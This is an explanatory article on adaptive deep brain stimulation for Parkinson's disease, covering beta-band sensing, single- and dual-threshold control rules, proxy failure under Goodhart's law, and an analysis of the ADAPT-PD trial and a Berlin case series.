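# Objective specification for adaptive deep brain stimulation and other closed-loop neural controllers

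## How a brain stimulator is given an objective

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) treats Parkinson's disease and several other brain disorders. A surgeon places thin leads, each with a few electrodes near its tip, in a structure deep in the brain and connects them under the skin to a battery-powered pulse generator. Join, Orłowski and colleagues (2025) report in *A model-free control strategy for selective disruption of parkinsonian brain oscillations* that more than 160,000 people have received such implants. In the usual form, continuous DBS (cDBS), a clinician sets the strength, rate and width of the pulses, and the device repeats them until someone changes the settings.

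As medication takes effect and wears off during the day, a person with Parkinson's disease can have hours of slowness and stiffness, or hours of dyskinesia, the involuntary movements that too much treatment can cause. One fixed strength of stimulation may therefore be too low in the morning and too high after lunch. Adaptive deep brain stimulation (aDBS) tries to address this with a device that measures a signal from the brain and adjusts its own strength in response. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Medtronic's version in February 2025. According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025), it has been sold in Japan since 2020 and in Europe since January 2025. Newronika (2026), a Milan firm, announced European certification for its own adaptive system in July 2026.

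No electrode measures whether a person is doing well, so engineers and clinicians define a brain stimulator's objective using a signal that electrodes can measure and a rule for responding to it. They rely on a series of assumptions to connect that rule to how well the patient is doing.

### What the implant measures

The electrodes that deliver the pulses can also record the local field potential, the summed electrical activity of the surrounding tissue. Currents flow across the membranes of neurons, mainly at the synapses where one neuron acts on another, and change the voltage nearby. *Simulation of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Control Schemes* models the recorded voltage as the sum of all these synaptic currents, each divided by its distance from the electrode, so near cells contribute more than far ones. The recording shows activity that many neurons share rather than the activity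 of any single neuron, because currents that rise and fall together add up while unrelated ones largely cancel.

Shared activity often takes the form of a rhythm. In Parkinson's disease the rhythms of most interest lie at about 13 to 30 cycles per second (hertz), the beta band, and they tend to be strong when the patient is slow and stiff. To put a number on that strength, the implant applies a Fourier transform, a calculation that rewrites a stretch of recording as a sum of pure waves of different frequencies. Band power is the squared size of those waves, added up over the chosen band:

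P = Σ |X(f)|², summed over every frequency f in the band

Here X(f) is the component of the recording at frequency f, and |X(f)| is its size. A wave twice as large contributes four times the power.

The formula leaves open how to measure beta power, which involves several design decisions. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes the method used in Medtronic's implant, the Percept. It samples the signal 250 times a second and measures power in a band 5 hertz wide around the largest peak in the patient's own recording. These peaks average about two millionths of a volt. Newronika's AlphaDBS, according to *Improvement of gait with adaptive deep brain stimulation*, divides the strength of the patient's beta band by the total from 5 to 34 hertz. If the signal becomes stronger at every frequency,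 the Percept's figure goes up and the AlphaDBS figure hardly changes. The band the Percept measures may also lie outside the beta range, because the device accepts peaks from 8 hertz upwards. About a fifth of the peaks that clinicians found in patients on medication were below the beta band.

### The loop

A quantity that a device responds to is its control signal. With band power as the control signal, the device runs through the same steps over and over:

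1. The implant records the voltage between contacts on the lead.
2. A chip turns the latest stretch of recording into a single number, the band power.
3. The device compares that number with one or more stored thresholds. A crossing counts only if it lasts for a set time, which keeps a brief jolt from triggering a change.
4. If the crossing counts, the device raises or lowers the amplitude, the strength of each pulse, at a preset speed. It stops at the amplitude limits, the lowest and highest strengths that the clinician allows.
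5. The new amplitude acts on the tissue, and the implant records again.

A change in amplitude can take from a quarter of a second to 30 minutes, according to the FDA summary. Medtronic offers two control rules. Single-threshold control responds when the signal crosses one level, and dual-threshold control is designed to keep the signal between two levels. Newronika uses a linear rule that resets the current once a minute based on the recent average of beta, again between a minimum and a maximum.

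The last step closes the loop. Each new recording reflects the effect of the stimulation, mixed with everything else that changes the signal, such as a dose of medication, a walk or the heartbeat. Control engineers call these other influences disturbances. Some of them should change the stimulation, such as a pill starting to work, and others, such as the heartbeat, should not, but both kinds appear in the band-power figure only as a rise or a fall. The Percept reduces the effect of the unwanted ones by averaging the signal and waiting before it responds.

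### From wellbeing to a threshold

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the thing people want. Many automatic devices use proxies, and FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) separates the variable a device should control from the feedback variable its sensor supplies. The guidance was written for machines such as ventilators and insulin pumps, but parts of it apply to brain implants. In one of its examples, a device that supplies oxygen to newborns is meant to control the oxygen in their arteries but reads a pulse oximeter. Only one step links the reading to the aim, and a blood sample can check it. A brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease depends on a longer chain of steps, most of which have no equivalent check.

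| Link | In Parkinson's disease | Who chooses it | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | How the person's life is going | The patient | All the time, outside the device |
| Clinical outcome | On-time (hours of good symptom control) from a diary; rating scales | Researchers and the manufacturer running a trial | Usually once per trial |
| Symptom | Slowness, stiffness | Researchers in general, the clinician for each patient | At clinic visits |
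| Control signal | Power in a narrow band between 8 and 30 hertz | Researchers propose it, the manufacturer builds it in, the clinician picks the band | The type with new devices or software, the band at set-up or reprogramming |
| Thresholds and amplitude limits | Stored numbers for each side of the brain | The clinician, following the manufacturer's procedure | Over several visits, then periodically |

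The manufacturer also limits which objectives a clinician can choose. Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, programmed eight patients in Berlin on the commercial Medtronic system and could not use other promising rhythms because the product offers only a limited choice of signals and rules. A clinician who thinks beta is the wrong signal for a particular patient can turn adaptation off but cannot set the device to follow a different one.

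Within those bounds, the clinician sets most of the objective. In the main trial of the Medtronic system, described by Stanslaski and colleagues, the clinician set the upper amplitude limit at the highest amplitude that controlled symptoms with few side effects, and then the lower limit at the lowest amplitude that still controlled them. For dual-threshold control, the clinician next recorded the signal for 30 seconds at each amplitude, with the patient off medication, and stored the averages as the thresholds. Symptoms enter the objective here through a clinical examination over a day or two.

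Busch and colleagues followed the manufacturer's guidance. They let the implant log beta power at home for several days and set the two thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the daytime values. These percentiles don't measure symptoms, and half of the logged values will lie outside the thresholds whether the patient has been well or unwell all week. The team treated the thresholds as a first approximation and corrected them by watching the patients. This took an average of 7.8 programming visits, and as many as 13, before the settings were satisfactory or the patient gave up on adaptive stimulation. Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, advise periodic reassessment because beta activity shifts with medication, the progress of the disease and the stimulation itself.

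The amplitude limits are probably a larger part of the objective than their name suggests. Some early adaptive systems could reduce stimulation to zero, and in at least one study this occasionally brought symptoms back. The later trial therefore set the lower limit at a strength that still gave acceptable relief. For the Berlin patients who stayed on adaptive stimulation, the clinician had set most of the dose in advance. The signal could adjust the amplitude only between the final limits, which were on average 0.58 milliamps apart, whereas a typical fixed setting had been about 2 milliamps.

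The links also change at different speeds. The amplitude can change within a second and the thresholds over weeks or months, but the type of signal changes only when a manufacturer releases something new. The stimulator can therefore follow its rule correctly a very large number of times while a wrong assumption higher in the chain goes uncorrected.

### Rules and rewards

Most present adaptive stimulators apply a fixed rule and do not optimise treatment in the mathematical sense. Join and colleagues list the feedback methods that researchers have tried in patients: switching between two levels, stimulating in proportion to the signal (with or without a term for accumulated past error), and dual-threshold control. None of these controllers computes a score for how well the patient is doing or searches for a better policy. Their objective is implicit in the choice of signal, thresholds and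 limits. One could write it for a given patient as "hold this rhythm between these levels, with no less than this current and no more than that", but the device stores only the numerical settings.

A device can therefore fail without any internal sign of failure. At the first follow-up visit in Berlin, Busch and colleagues found stimulation stuck at its upper or lower limit in 6 of 16 brain hemispheres. The rule was running correctly in all six, so a person had to read the log to see that the thresholds were set wrong.

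A more explicit objective has its own problems. Join and colleagues used a computer model of two connected brain regions to test a controller that continually adjusts stimulation to bring the beta rhythm closer to a stated target. Zero was the natural target, but it could leave the controller stuck at a strength that suppressed the rhythm but was needlessly high, so the team used a small positive target. When they added noise, they had to raise the target from 0.1 to 5 because the signal could no longer reach 0.1, and the controller would have gone to maximum strength for no therapeutic benefit. This is only a simulation, but the problems came from the stated target, not from a fault in the controller.

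Some controllers go further and maximise a reward function, an explicit formula that assigns a number to each result and that anyone with access can read. Such a controller searches for whatever raises the number, including ways its designers never considered, whereas a threshold rule does not change over time. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe whether a device will itself determine therapeutic objectives, for example by choosing the target level. With threshold devices, the clinician sets these objectives.

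### Goodhart's law and four ways for a proxy to fail

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* pairs this with the better-known version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both are called Goodhart's law. The usual examples involve people who adapt to being measured, such as teachers who teach to the test. But Goodhart's wording requires only control, so it also covers adaptive stimulators, which exert control all day, even though brain tissue has no stake in how it is measured.

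The expected damage depends on how strongly the controller optimises the proxy and on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the gap between proxy and goal follows a bell curve, only a very weak form of the law holds. When very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, a higher score among the highest proxy scores goes with a worse result. Present devices look fairly well protected from this severe form because a threshold rule does not search for extreme scores and the amplitude limits cap its response to any that occur. A reward-maximising controller loses part of that protection. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a study of software agents trained by reward, found the Goodhart effect across a wide range of environments.

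David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant developed the standard classification of these failures. As *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises it, a proxy can fail because it differs somewhat from the goal, because its relation to the goal breaks down at extremes, because changing the proxy does not change the goal, or because someone games it. A slightly different division is more useful for brain implants, because gaming hardly arises, measurement errors need their own category, and the goal, which Manheim and Garrabrant take as given, is often in doubt in medicine. A house with a hallway thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21 can illustrate the differences.

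The sensor may mismeasure the signal. If afternoon sun falls on a thermostat's thermometer, it can read 24°C while the hallway is at 17°C, and the heating stays off. In an implant, the equivalent is an artefact, a recorded signal that comes from movement, the heart or the stimulator rather than the brain activity of interest. Better hardware or filtering can help, and an engineer can often find the fault from the raw recording without meeting the patient.

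The signal may be accurate but only loosely tied to the symptom, just as a thermometer in the hallway can correctly show 20 degrees while the north-facing bedroom is at 16. A more precise thermometer would not help. The owner has to put a second one in the bedroom or accept that the hallway temperature is only a rough guide.

Stimulation may change the relationship between the recorded signal and the symptom. An implant's pulses could quiet a rhythm at the electrode without relieving the symptom that used to rise and fall with it. Similarly, the hallway and bedroom of an unheated house warm and cool together with the weather, so the hallway temperature is a good guide to the bedroom's. If the only radiator is then installed beside the hallway thermostat, the hallway warms within minutes, the heating shuts off, and the bedroom stays cold. The old temperature records are still correct, but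 they were made when the weather warmed both rooms. Recordings made with the stimulator off, however many there are, cannot show whether stimulation changes how the signal relates to the symptom, so someone has to compare the two while the device is running.

Finally, the symptom may not be what matters most to the person. A heating system can keep every room at 20 degrees by every thermometer and still make the occupant miserable because the loud boiler keeps them awake. No sensor registers a problem, and the system meets the standard the installer worked to. The occupant might well choose a cooler house and a quiet night, but the installer will only learn that by asking.

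## Parkinson's disease: the ADAPT-PD trial of beta-controlled stimulation

The evidence for Medtronic's adaptive system comes mainly from one clinical trial, ADAPT-PD, which ran at ten centres in North America and Europe. According to their diaries, most participants did about as well on adaptive stimulation as on continuous stimulation, and some did clearly better. Nearly all of them kept using adaptive stimulation. However, their preferences matched their diaries only loosely, and the trial's design does not establish whether following beta power helped them.

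### The case for beta power

Researchers settled on beta power because it changes with both the disease and its treatment. Koeglsperger and colleagues summarise evidence that beta rhythms are stronger than normal when a patient is off medication, both in the subthalamic nucleus and in the globus pallidus internus, the two deep structures that surgeons usually target. The strength of these rhythms correlates more closely with slowness than with stiffness. Levodopa, the main Parkinson's drug, and DBS both weaken them as symptoms ease. A feedback controller needs a signal like this, which rises as a dose wears off and falls as stimulation takes effect.

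Simon Little and colleagues published the first human test in 2013. They tested patients soon after surgery, using a single beta threshold below which stimulation fell to zero. Stanslaski and colleagues recount that this worked even though the stimulator was active less than half the time in patients off medication. Some patients felt tingling when the amplitude changed, depending on how quickly it rose or fell. Other short studies followed, with estimated energy savings of roughly 48 to 74%, and these results made a longer trial at home seem worthwhile.

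The link between beta and symptoms is much weaker across patients. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that beta explains only about 17 to 20% of the variance in motor symptom severity between patients, a correlation of a little over 0.4. A neurologist who knew only a patient's beta power could infer little about how ill that patient was, and even less about tremor, which beta does not track.

An adaptive stimulator compares a patient's current signal with thresholds from the same patient's earlier recordings, not with other patients' signals. Control therefore depends on how closely beta and symptoms move together within one person over a day. Heart rate, similarly, is a fair guide to whether someone has just climbed the stairs, even though it is a poor guide to which of two strangers is working harder. Koeglsperger and colleagues make this point, and it seems right, but it shows only that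 the 17 to 20% figure measures the wrong thing. Showing that beta is good enough for control would require an equally solid figure for variation within patients, which the review does not offer.

Some patients also have no usable beta signal. Clinicians in ADAPT-PD found a peak on at least one side of the brain in 85% of patients on medication, and on both sides in 65%. Scherer, Wiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *Inconsistent subthalamic local field potential beta activity*, examined recordings from 156 patients at seven centres and found beta on both sides in only 47%. They used stricter criteria, discarding peaks that came from outside the subthalamic nucleus or did not reappear in a repeat recording. In ADAPT-PD, peaks below the beta range also counted, and some physicians checked for a signal before inviting patients to enrol. Scherer and colleagues found beta on at least one side in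 84% of patients, close to the ADAPT-PD figure, and one side was enough to enter the trial.

### Two control rules

Medtronic's two modes use the same signal but work on very different timescales. Stanslaski and colleagues describe both in detail.

Single-threshold control is the fast mode. The implant updates its estimate of band power every tenth of a second. If the power stays above the threshold for a time the clinician sets between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds, the implant raises the stimulation amplitude to its upper limit, by default in a quarter of a second. If the power stays below the threshold, the implant lowers the amplitude to its lower limit just as quickly. After each change, it stops using the signal for about half a second because the change disturbs the recording. The designers wanted to interrupt beta bursts lasting more than half a second, which earlier research had linked to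 worse symptoms. When power crosses the threshold on one side of the brain, the stimulation changes on both sides.

In the slower dual-threshold mode, stimulation amplitude rises when the beta signal is above the upper threshold, falls when it is below the lower threshold, and stays constant in the neutral zone between them. The signal must remain outside this zone for 1.2 to 2 seconds before the device responds. The default ramp takes 2.5 minutes upwards and 5 minutes downwards, and clinicians in the trial could set either between 1 and 10 minutes. This mode is meant to follow the slower rise and fall of beta as levodopa wears off and takes effect again, rather than individual bursts. If only one side of the brain has a usable signal, that signal can control stimulation on both sides.

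Suppose a patient's beta power ranges from 100 to 600 units over the day. Koeglsperger and colleagues give a typical recipe for the thresholds. The single threshold goes halfway up the range:

100 + 0.5 × (600 − 100) = 350

The dual thresholds go a fifth of the range in from each end:

lower: 100 + 0.2 × (600 − 100) = 200

upper: 600 − 0.2 × (600 − 100) = 500

In this example, the clinician sets amplitude limits of 2 and 3 milliamps, close to the trial averages, and the patient takes a levodopa pill at 7:45. The readings below are invented and smoothed.

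| Time | Beta power | Single threshold at 350 | Dual thresholds at 200 and 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:30, last dose worn off | 550 | 3 mA | 3 mA |
| 8:15, pill starts to work | 400 | 3 mA | Stays at 3 mA |
| 8:30 | 300 | Drops to 2 mA as the signal passes 350 | Stays at 3 mA |
| 9:00, full effect | 150 | 2 mA | Falls to 2 mA over about five minutes |
| 11:00, pill wearing off | 300 | 2 mA | Stays at 2 mA |
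| 11:30 | 400 | Jumps to 3 mA as the signal passes 350 | Stays at 2 mA |
| 12:00, worn off | 550 | 3 mA | Rises to 3 mA over about two and a half minutes |

Under dual-threshold control, the device delivers 3 milliamps at 8:30 and 2 milliamps at 11:00, although the reading is 300 both times. It holds the last amplitude it reached, so stimulation depends on the signal's earlier values as well as its current one. Between 8:15 and 9:00 the patient gets full stimulation while the pill is working, which can cause dyskinesia. Between 11:00 and 12:00 the pill is wearing off and stimulation is still low. Moving the thresholds closer together would shorten both periods, but the amplitude would change more often.

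In a real recording, beta comes in bursts, so a single-threshold device may switch many times a minute where the table shows two changes in a morning. Stimulation also lowers beta, so the dual-threshold ramp at noon might stop at 2.4 milliamps, once the rising current had brought beta back under 500.

The method for setting the threshold also matters. In ADAPT-PD the clinician averaged the signal with stimulation off and again at the upper amplitude limit, and the default single threshold lay 75% of the way between the two. If those averages were 600 and 100, and the 75% is counted down from the higher one, the threshold would be 225 rather than the midpoint of 350. With the same brain signal, the patient would then spend much more of the morning at 3 milliamps.

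### Who took part

*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025, *JAMA Neurology*) reports the trial's main results. The trial enrolled 68 people who already had Medtronic implants and were stable on continuous stimulation and medication. Another 17 people with leads that steer the current in one direction formed a separate group, and some of the safety figures include them.

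Participants first spent about a month on their usual continuous settings. Clinicians then took up to two months to set up and adjust both adaptive modes. Participants who found both modes acceptable spent 30 days on each, in random order and without being told which was which, while those who found only one acceptable spent 30 days on that one. Afterwards, participants could stay on the mode they liked for about ten more months.

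Of the 68 patients, 52 began the set-up phase and 45 reached the evaluation. Thirty of these tried both modes, ten tried only the dual-threshold mode and five tried only the single-threshold mode, so the dual-threshold comparison had 40 patients and the single-threshold comparison had 35. Most of the patients who left early did so at screening. According to Stanslaski and colleagues, 11 had no usable peak: six had too much artefact, four had a peak that was too weak or outside the permitted band, and one left before recording any data.

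A mode counted as acceptable only if patient and clinician judged it at least as effective as continuous stimulation and it caused no side effects that significantly interfered with daily life. This rule is sensible for treating patients, but it removed people who did worse on adaptive stimulation before the main measurement began. It excluded 8 of the 43 patients whose clinicians managed to set up the single-threshold mode, and 6 of the 46 whose clinicians managed to set up the dual-threshold mode, from the comparison for that mode.

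### What counted as success

The main measure was good on-time, meaning on-time without troublesome dyskinesia. For at least three days, patients recorded in a diary every half hour whether they were on, off or asleep, and whether dyskinesia bothered them. Under the original plan, adaptive stimulation succeeded for a patient if good on-time was no more than one standard deviation below the baseline under continuous stimulation. The adaptive mode would meet its goal if it succeeded for more than half the patients.

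During its review, the FDA found a statistical flaw in this plan. The researchers had intended to use an exact binomial test, which assumes a fixed criterion for whether each patient passes, but their criterion depended on the standard deviation of the sample. A few patients with very bad results would increase the standard deviation and make it easier for the others to pass. The distribution of changes was in fact skewed for single-threshold control, so the risk of a false positive was higher than the plan allowed for.

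The replacement criterion was a fixed limit, under which a patient succeeded if adaptive stimulation reduced good on-time by less than two hours a day. This is stricter than the original criterion, so the change was not made to rescue the result. *Chronic Adaptive DBS Provides Similar "On" Time with Trend of Improvement*, an earlier conference report by Bronte-Stewart, gave success rates of 95% for dual-threshold and 92% for single-threshold control, apparently on the original criterion. With the two-hour limit, the rates were 91% and 79%. Because the criterion changed after the data were in, the FDA treated the results as descriptive and not as a formal test.

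Even the stricter limit is lenient. A patient could lose nearly two hours of good on-time a day and still count among the 91%, although the FDA regards a change of one hour as clinically significant. The 91% is the share of patients who did not get much worse, but it is easy to misread as the share who benefited.

Here too, the exclusions affect the results, especially for single-threshold control. When the FDA included everyone whose clinician had managed to set up a mode, even those who then found it unacceptable, the success rates fell to 79% for dual-threshold and 64% for single-threshold control. Dual-threshold control still met the trial's goal of a lower confidence limit above 50%, but the limit for single-threshold control was 46%.

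### Hours, energy and side effects

On average, patients gained good hours. The FDA's figures, which fill in missing diaries by statistical estimation, are these:

| Hours per day | Continuous | Adaptive | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good on-time, dual threshold | 12.3 | 13.6 | +1.3 |
| Good on-time, single threshold | 12.2 | 12.9 | +0.6 |
| Off-time, dual threshold | 2.8 | 1.3 | −1.6 |
| Off-time, single threshold | 2.8 | 2.1 | −0.7 |

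Only the dual-threshold gain passes the one-hour mark. Bronte-Stewart and colleagues call the improvement in on-time exploratory, and individual results varied widely. The standard deviation of the change was 3.0 hours for dual-threshold control and 3.6 hours for single-threshold control. Koeglsperger and colleagues note that starting DBS or a similar device therapy often adds three to five good hours a day, but they would expect about an hour from reprogramming an existing continuous stimulator.

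The secondary measure was total electrical energy delivered. For a device that controls current, this is

energy per unit of time = current² × pulse rate × pulse width × impedance

where impedance is the resistance of the electrodes and tissue. The current enters as a square, so even a modest cut in amplitude saves a fair amount. Average energy fell by 15% with single-threshold and 13% with dual-threshold control, far less than the short laboratory studies had suggested.

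People care about stimulation energy mainly because a longer-lasting battery delays replacement surgery, but it was a poor proxy for battery life. In the FDA's analysis, the typical patient on dual-threshold control gained about 5% in battery life, while the typical patient on single-threshold control lost about 4% despite using less stimulation energy. Sensing and computing also use power, and the single-threshold mode samples the signal four times as often as the dual-threshold mode.

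Stimulation-related side effects were common in the set-up phase, while clinicians were adjusting the settings. Across both groups, 39 of 70 participants had at least one in that phase, mostly worse Parkinson's symptoms or dyskinesia, and 17 of 60 had one in the evaluation phase. Only 4 of 85 had one during the month or so on continuous stimulation, though they had entered the trial on settings that already suited them. Bronte-Stewart and colleagues found no serious device-related events through the long-term follow-up. Later, in an optional extension, one participant had a fall and a spinal fracture that the FDA lists as serious device-related events. Koeglsperger and colleagues object that the trial had no group on continuous stimulation over the same period and no rates adjusted for time on the device, so nobody can say whether adaptive stimulation is as safe as continuous stimulation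 or only fairly safe.

### Preference and on-time

At the end of the evaluation, 44 of the 45 participants chose to stay on adaptive stimulation, 27 in the dual-threshold mode and 17 in the single-threshold mode. Medtronic's overview of the trial, *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*, overstates this result by saying that 98% "preferred" adaptive stimulation. Returning to continuous stimulation meant leaving the study, so some participants may have stayed to keep the option of adaptive stimulation. When the investigators asked about preference directly, 28 of 40 participants preferred the dual-threshold mode to their old continuous therapy, 4 preferred the old therapy and 8 had no preference. For the single-threshold mode, 22 of 33 preferred it, 7 preferred the old therapy and 4 had no preference. About 70% is therefore a better estimate of preference than 98%.

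Other measures changed little. On the PDQ-39, a questionnaire about life with Parkinson's disease, the average score changed by less than one point out of 100 in either mode. A general quality-of-life questionnaire showed no meaningful change at the evaluation or over the following months. Participants also wore a movement-tracking watch, but its scores did not correlate with the standard measures. The FDA suggests that the watch's software may have missed small changes, or that a watch on one wrist cannot detect movement in the rest of the body.

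In their review, Koeglsperger and colleagues claim that about 45% of patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though it gave them fewer hours of good on-time than continuous stimulation. If true, this would be a large gap between the outcome that researchers chose and what patients wanted. But they do not show how they arrived at the figure.

The figure may come from its own counts. On single-threshold control, 13 patients had more good on-time than before and 16 had less. On dual-threshold control, 22 had more and 13 had less. Good on-time therefore fell in 29 of 64 comparisons, or 45%. If this is the source, the figure ignores which treatment patients preferred and counts twice anyone who tried both modes. Scherer and colleagues, whose author list overlaps with the review's, similarly count 36 "cases" with improved on-time and 32 without. Their total of 68 happens to match the number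 of people enrolled, but only 45 people reached the evaluation. They almost certainly counted comparisons with a completed diary, which also total 68, with 30 for one mode and 38 for the other.

The 45% could instead be an actual count of patients. The review also notes that patients were nearly as likely to choose a mode with worse on-time as one with better on-time. If about 20 of the 44 who stayed on adaptive stimulation had less good on-time in the mode they chose, that would also be 45%. It is impossible to tell without the individual data.

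The published totals put bounds on how often patients preferred adaptive stimulation despite recording less good on-time in their diaries. On single-threshold control, 16 patients had less good on-time, but only 11 people preferred their old therapy or had no preference. At least 5 of the 16 must therefore have preferred adaptive stimulation, assuming that all 16 answered the questionnaire. The same arithmetic gives at least 1 for dual-threshold control. At most, patients preferred adaptive stimulation in all 29 comparisons where good on-time fell. The mismatch thus occurred in 6 to 29 of the 68 comparisons, or 9 to 43%. On the questionnaire's measure of preference, it reaches 45% only if all 29 count and comparisons with unchanged on-time are excluded.

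Some of the apparent worsening is probably noise. The diary covers only three days, so a patient who happened to have bad days then would count as worse. Small losses also count the same as large ones.

### Why patients might prefer fewer good hours

One explanation for patients' preference is that adaptive stimulation keeps their symptoms steadier. A daily total doesn't distinguish twelve good hours in one stretch from twelve interrupted by sudden bad spells, although the first makes a day much easier to plan. According to Medtronic's overview, the most common reason patients gave for preferring adaptive stimulation was that it dealt with fluctuations (66%), narrowly ahead of better motor symptoms (63%). Bocci, Prenassi and colleagues (2021), in *Eight-hours conventional versus adaptive deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, also found that motor scores varied less on adaptive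 stimulation when they compared the two kinds over about eight hours in freely moving patients. The ADAPT-PD diaries record the patient's state every half hour, so they could be used to test whether the number of switches between on and off predicts preference better than the daily total does.

Fewer side effects are another possible explanation, and 45% of patients gave this as a reason (unrelated to the review's 45%). Herrington, Beudel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Clinical and Neurophysiologic Predictors of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Response*, found that the average current was lower on adaptive stimulation by day and by night. But the trial's measures of voice problems barely changed, and time with troublesome dyskinesia was under an hour a day to begin with. If patients did have fewer side effects, the reduction was mostly in kinds that the trial did not measure well.

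Expectation may also have affected the results. Participants did not know which adaptive mode they were on, but they always knew when stimulation was adaptive. They had volunteered to try a new technology and received up to two months of extra attention from specialists. Expectation could have raised the diary scores as well as the preferences, so it does not automatically explain a gap between them. Still, it seems more likely to sway a patient's overall verdict on a therapy than half-hourly diary entries about whether they can move. Medtronic itself lists the lack of blinding and randomisation as a limitation and says it cannot conclude that adaptive stimulation is superior.

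Busch and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their eight Berlin patients, who reported on their condition from home during two weeks of each kind of stimulation. Overall well-being improved significantly on adaptive stimulation, but the improvement in movement fell just short of significance. These patients also knew which kind they were getting. Blinding is possible, as in the pilot study *Chronic adaptive versus conventional DBS response patterns in Parkinson’s disease*, which compares the two in a double-blind crossover.

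### Adaptation or reprogramming

A more basic problem is that every participant had continuous stimulation first, on the settings they arrived with, and then adaptive stimulation, on settings that a clinician had just spent up to two months tuning. No group had its continuous settings tuned as thoroughly. The average gain is about what Koeglsperger and colleagues would expect from ordinary reprogramming, so some of it may be due to the tuning rather than to adaptation.

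Several findings fit that suspicion. Bronte-Stewart and colleagues found no significant difference in success rates between single-threshold control, which can respond in under a second, and dual-threshold control, which takes minutes. Among 28 people who had tried both modes and answered the question, 11 preferred the dual threshold, 10 preferred the single threshold, and 7 had no clear preference. Patients with tremor did no worse than others, although beta does not track tremor. Koeglsperger and colleagues wonder whether success depends less on the algorithm than on something both algorithms share.

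Herrington and colleagues found no relation between changes in a patient's average daytime current and changes in good on-time (the correlations were 0.08 and −0.04), or between changes in nighttime current and changes in sleep quality. Patients who went on to choose the single-threshold mode had spent 43% of their time at the higher amplitude, compared with 32% for the others. This fits poorly with the idea that patients liked this mode because it gave them less stimulation.

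The timing of the stimulation may still matter, and beta may get it right. To test this, researchers would need to give the same patients the same average current with the same amount of variation, but at times unrelated to beta, for instance by replaying the amplitude changes from another day. If patients did just as well, the benefit would have come from the new limits, the extra programming or the variation itself. ADAPT-PD shows that most carefully selected patients can tolerate a beta-controlled stimulator and that many like it. It doesn't show that beta is the reason, because it compared adaptive stimulation only with the patients' old settings.

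## When beta power misreads the patient

ADAPT-PD's averages show little about what happens when beta power misrepresents an individual patient's state. The Berlin series is much smaller, but Busch and colleagues published the settings for each of their eight patients and traced several failures to a cause. In their patients and in several laboratory studies, artifacts from body movement or the heartbeat sometimes made the reading too high, and voluntary movement or tremor sometimes made it too low.

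### Eight patients at home

All eight patients had received their implants in the subthalamic nucleus, on average two and a half years earlier. The team did not select them for a strong beta signal or a particular symptom, so the series probably includes people whom a trial would have screened out. In four patients, the device had to control both sides of the brain from a recording on one side. Two of them had too noisy a signal on the other side, and in the other two, the electrode contacts that allowed recording were not the ones that relieved symptoms best.

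A phone app sent the patients the same questionnaire six times a day, at irregular moments, and gave them 15 minutes to answer. They answered it first on continuous stimulation and then on adaptive stimulation, once the programming was complete. On a scale from 1 to 9, average well-being rose from 5.92 to 6.73. It rose in all seven patients who finished the programming, and in three the rise was statistically significant. The average score for general movement rose from 5.47 to 6.20. The average for dyskinesia hardly changed because dyskinesia eased in four patients and worsened in three, significantly in two. Six of the eight patients were still using adaptive stimulation more than four months later.

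The patients knew which treatment they were getting, and they answered only about half of the questionnaires. Before the continuous phase, the team also had to change the contacts or the stimulation mode in 7 of 16 hemispheres because the implant could not record with the old ones. Doctors had mostly introduced the old settings to deal with leftover symptoms or side effects, so replacing them may have made the baseline worse than the patients' usual treatment. In one patient, the stimulation rate also rose from 85 to 125 hertz with the switch to adaptive stimulation. That patient's tremor and dyskinesia both improved, but the higher rate may have contributed as much as the adaptation.

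### Stuck at a limit

The six hemispheres in which stimulation was stuck at the first follow-up had badly placed thresholds. Under dual-threshold control, if the patient's beta power never reaches the upper threshold, the current falls once and doesn't rise again. If beta power never drops to the lower threshold, the current rises and stays up. In both cases the patient is back on fixed stimulation, but at the minimum or maximum strength the clinician had set.

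This happened to a 62-year-old man whose main complaint was his walking. The stimulation current on the left side of his brain rose and fell through the day as intended, but on the right it stayed at the upper limit most of the time. The team raised the thresholds for the right side from 110 and 270 units to 250 and 500, so that ordinary dips in his beta power would count as low.

For another patient, the team had no home recordings and set the thresholds from a short recording in the clinic. These thresholds were far too high for his daily life, so the current stayed at the lower limit while he still had the slowness and stiffness of an under-treated patient. Busch and colleagues concluded that short clinic recordings are unreliable for setting thresholds. One patient is weak evidence for that conclusion, but it matters because the ADAPT-PD procedure also took its thresholds from short clinic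 recordings. Clinicians also can't reuse thresholds that worked for someone else, because they vary widely between patients. The final upper thresholds in Berlin ranged from 225 to 3,160 units.

Good thresholds can also become outdated. In 3 of the 16 hemispheres, beta power drifted over several days, on top of its daily rise and fall, and the team had to keep adjusting the thresholds. As a hypothetical example, suppose a patient's beta runs between 200 and 600 units one week, with thresholds at 300 and 500, and between 350 and 750 the next. In the second week it never falls below 300, so the current goes up on the first morning and does not come down. Sleep can cause a similar problem every day. Beta falls overnight, which lowers the current, and if the upper threshold is too high, the current may not rise again when the patient gets up. The team had to correct long spells of poor movement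 in the morning, among other problems.

The Berlin team called a configuration satisfactory when the current followed beta without staying at either limit and the patient had no severe symptoms from too much or too little stimulation. This test is a sensible way to catch faults like these, but it assumes that the patient needs changing stimulation. A constant current would look like a programming failure even in a patient who would do best on one.

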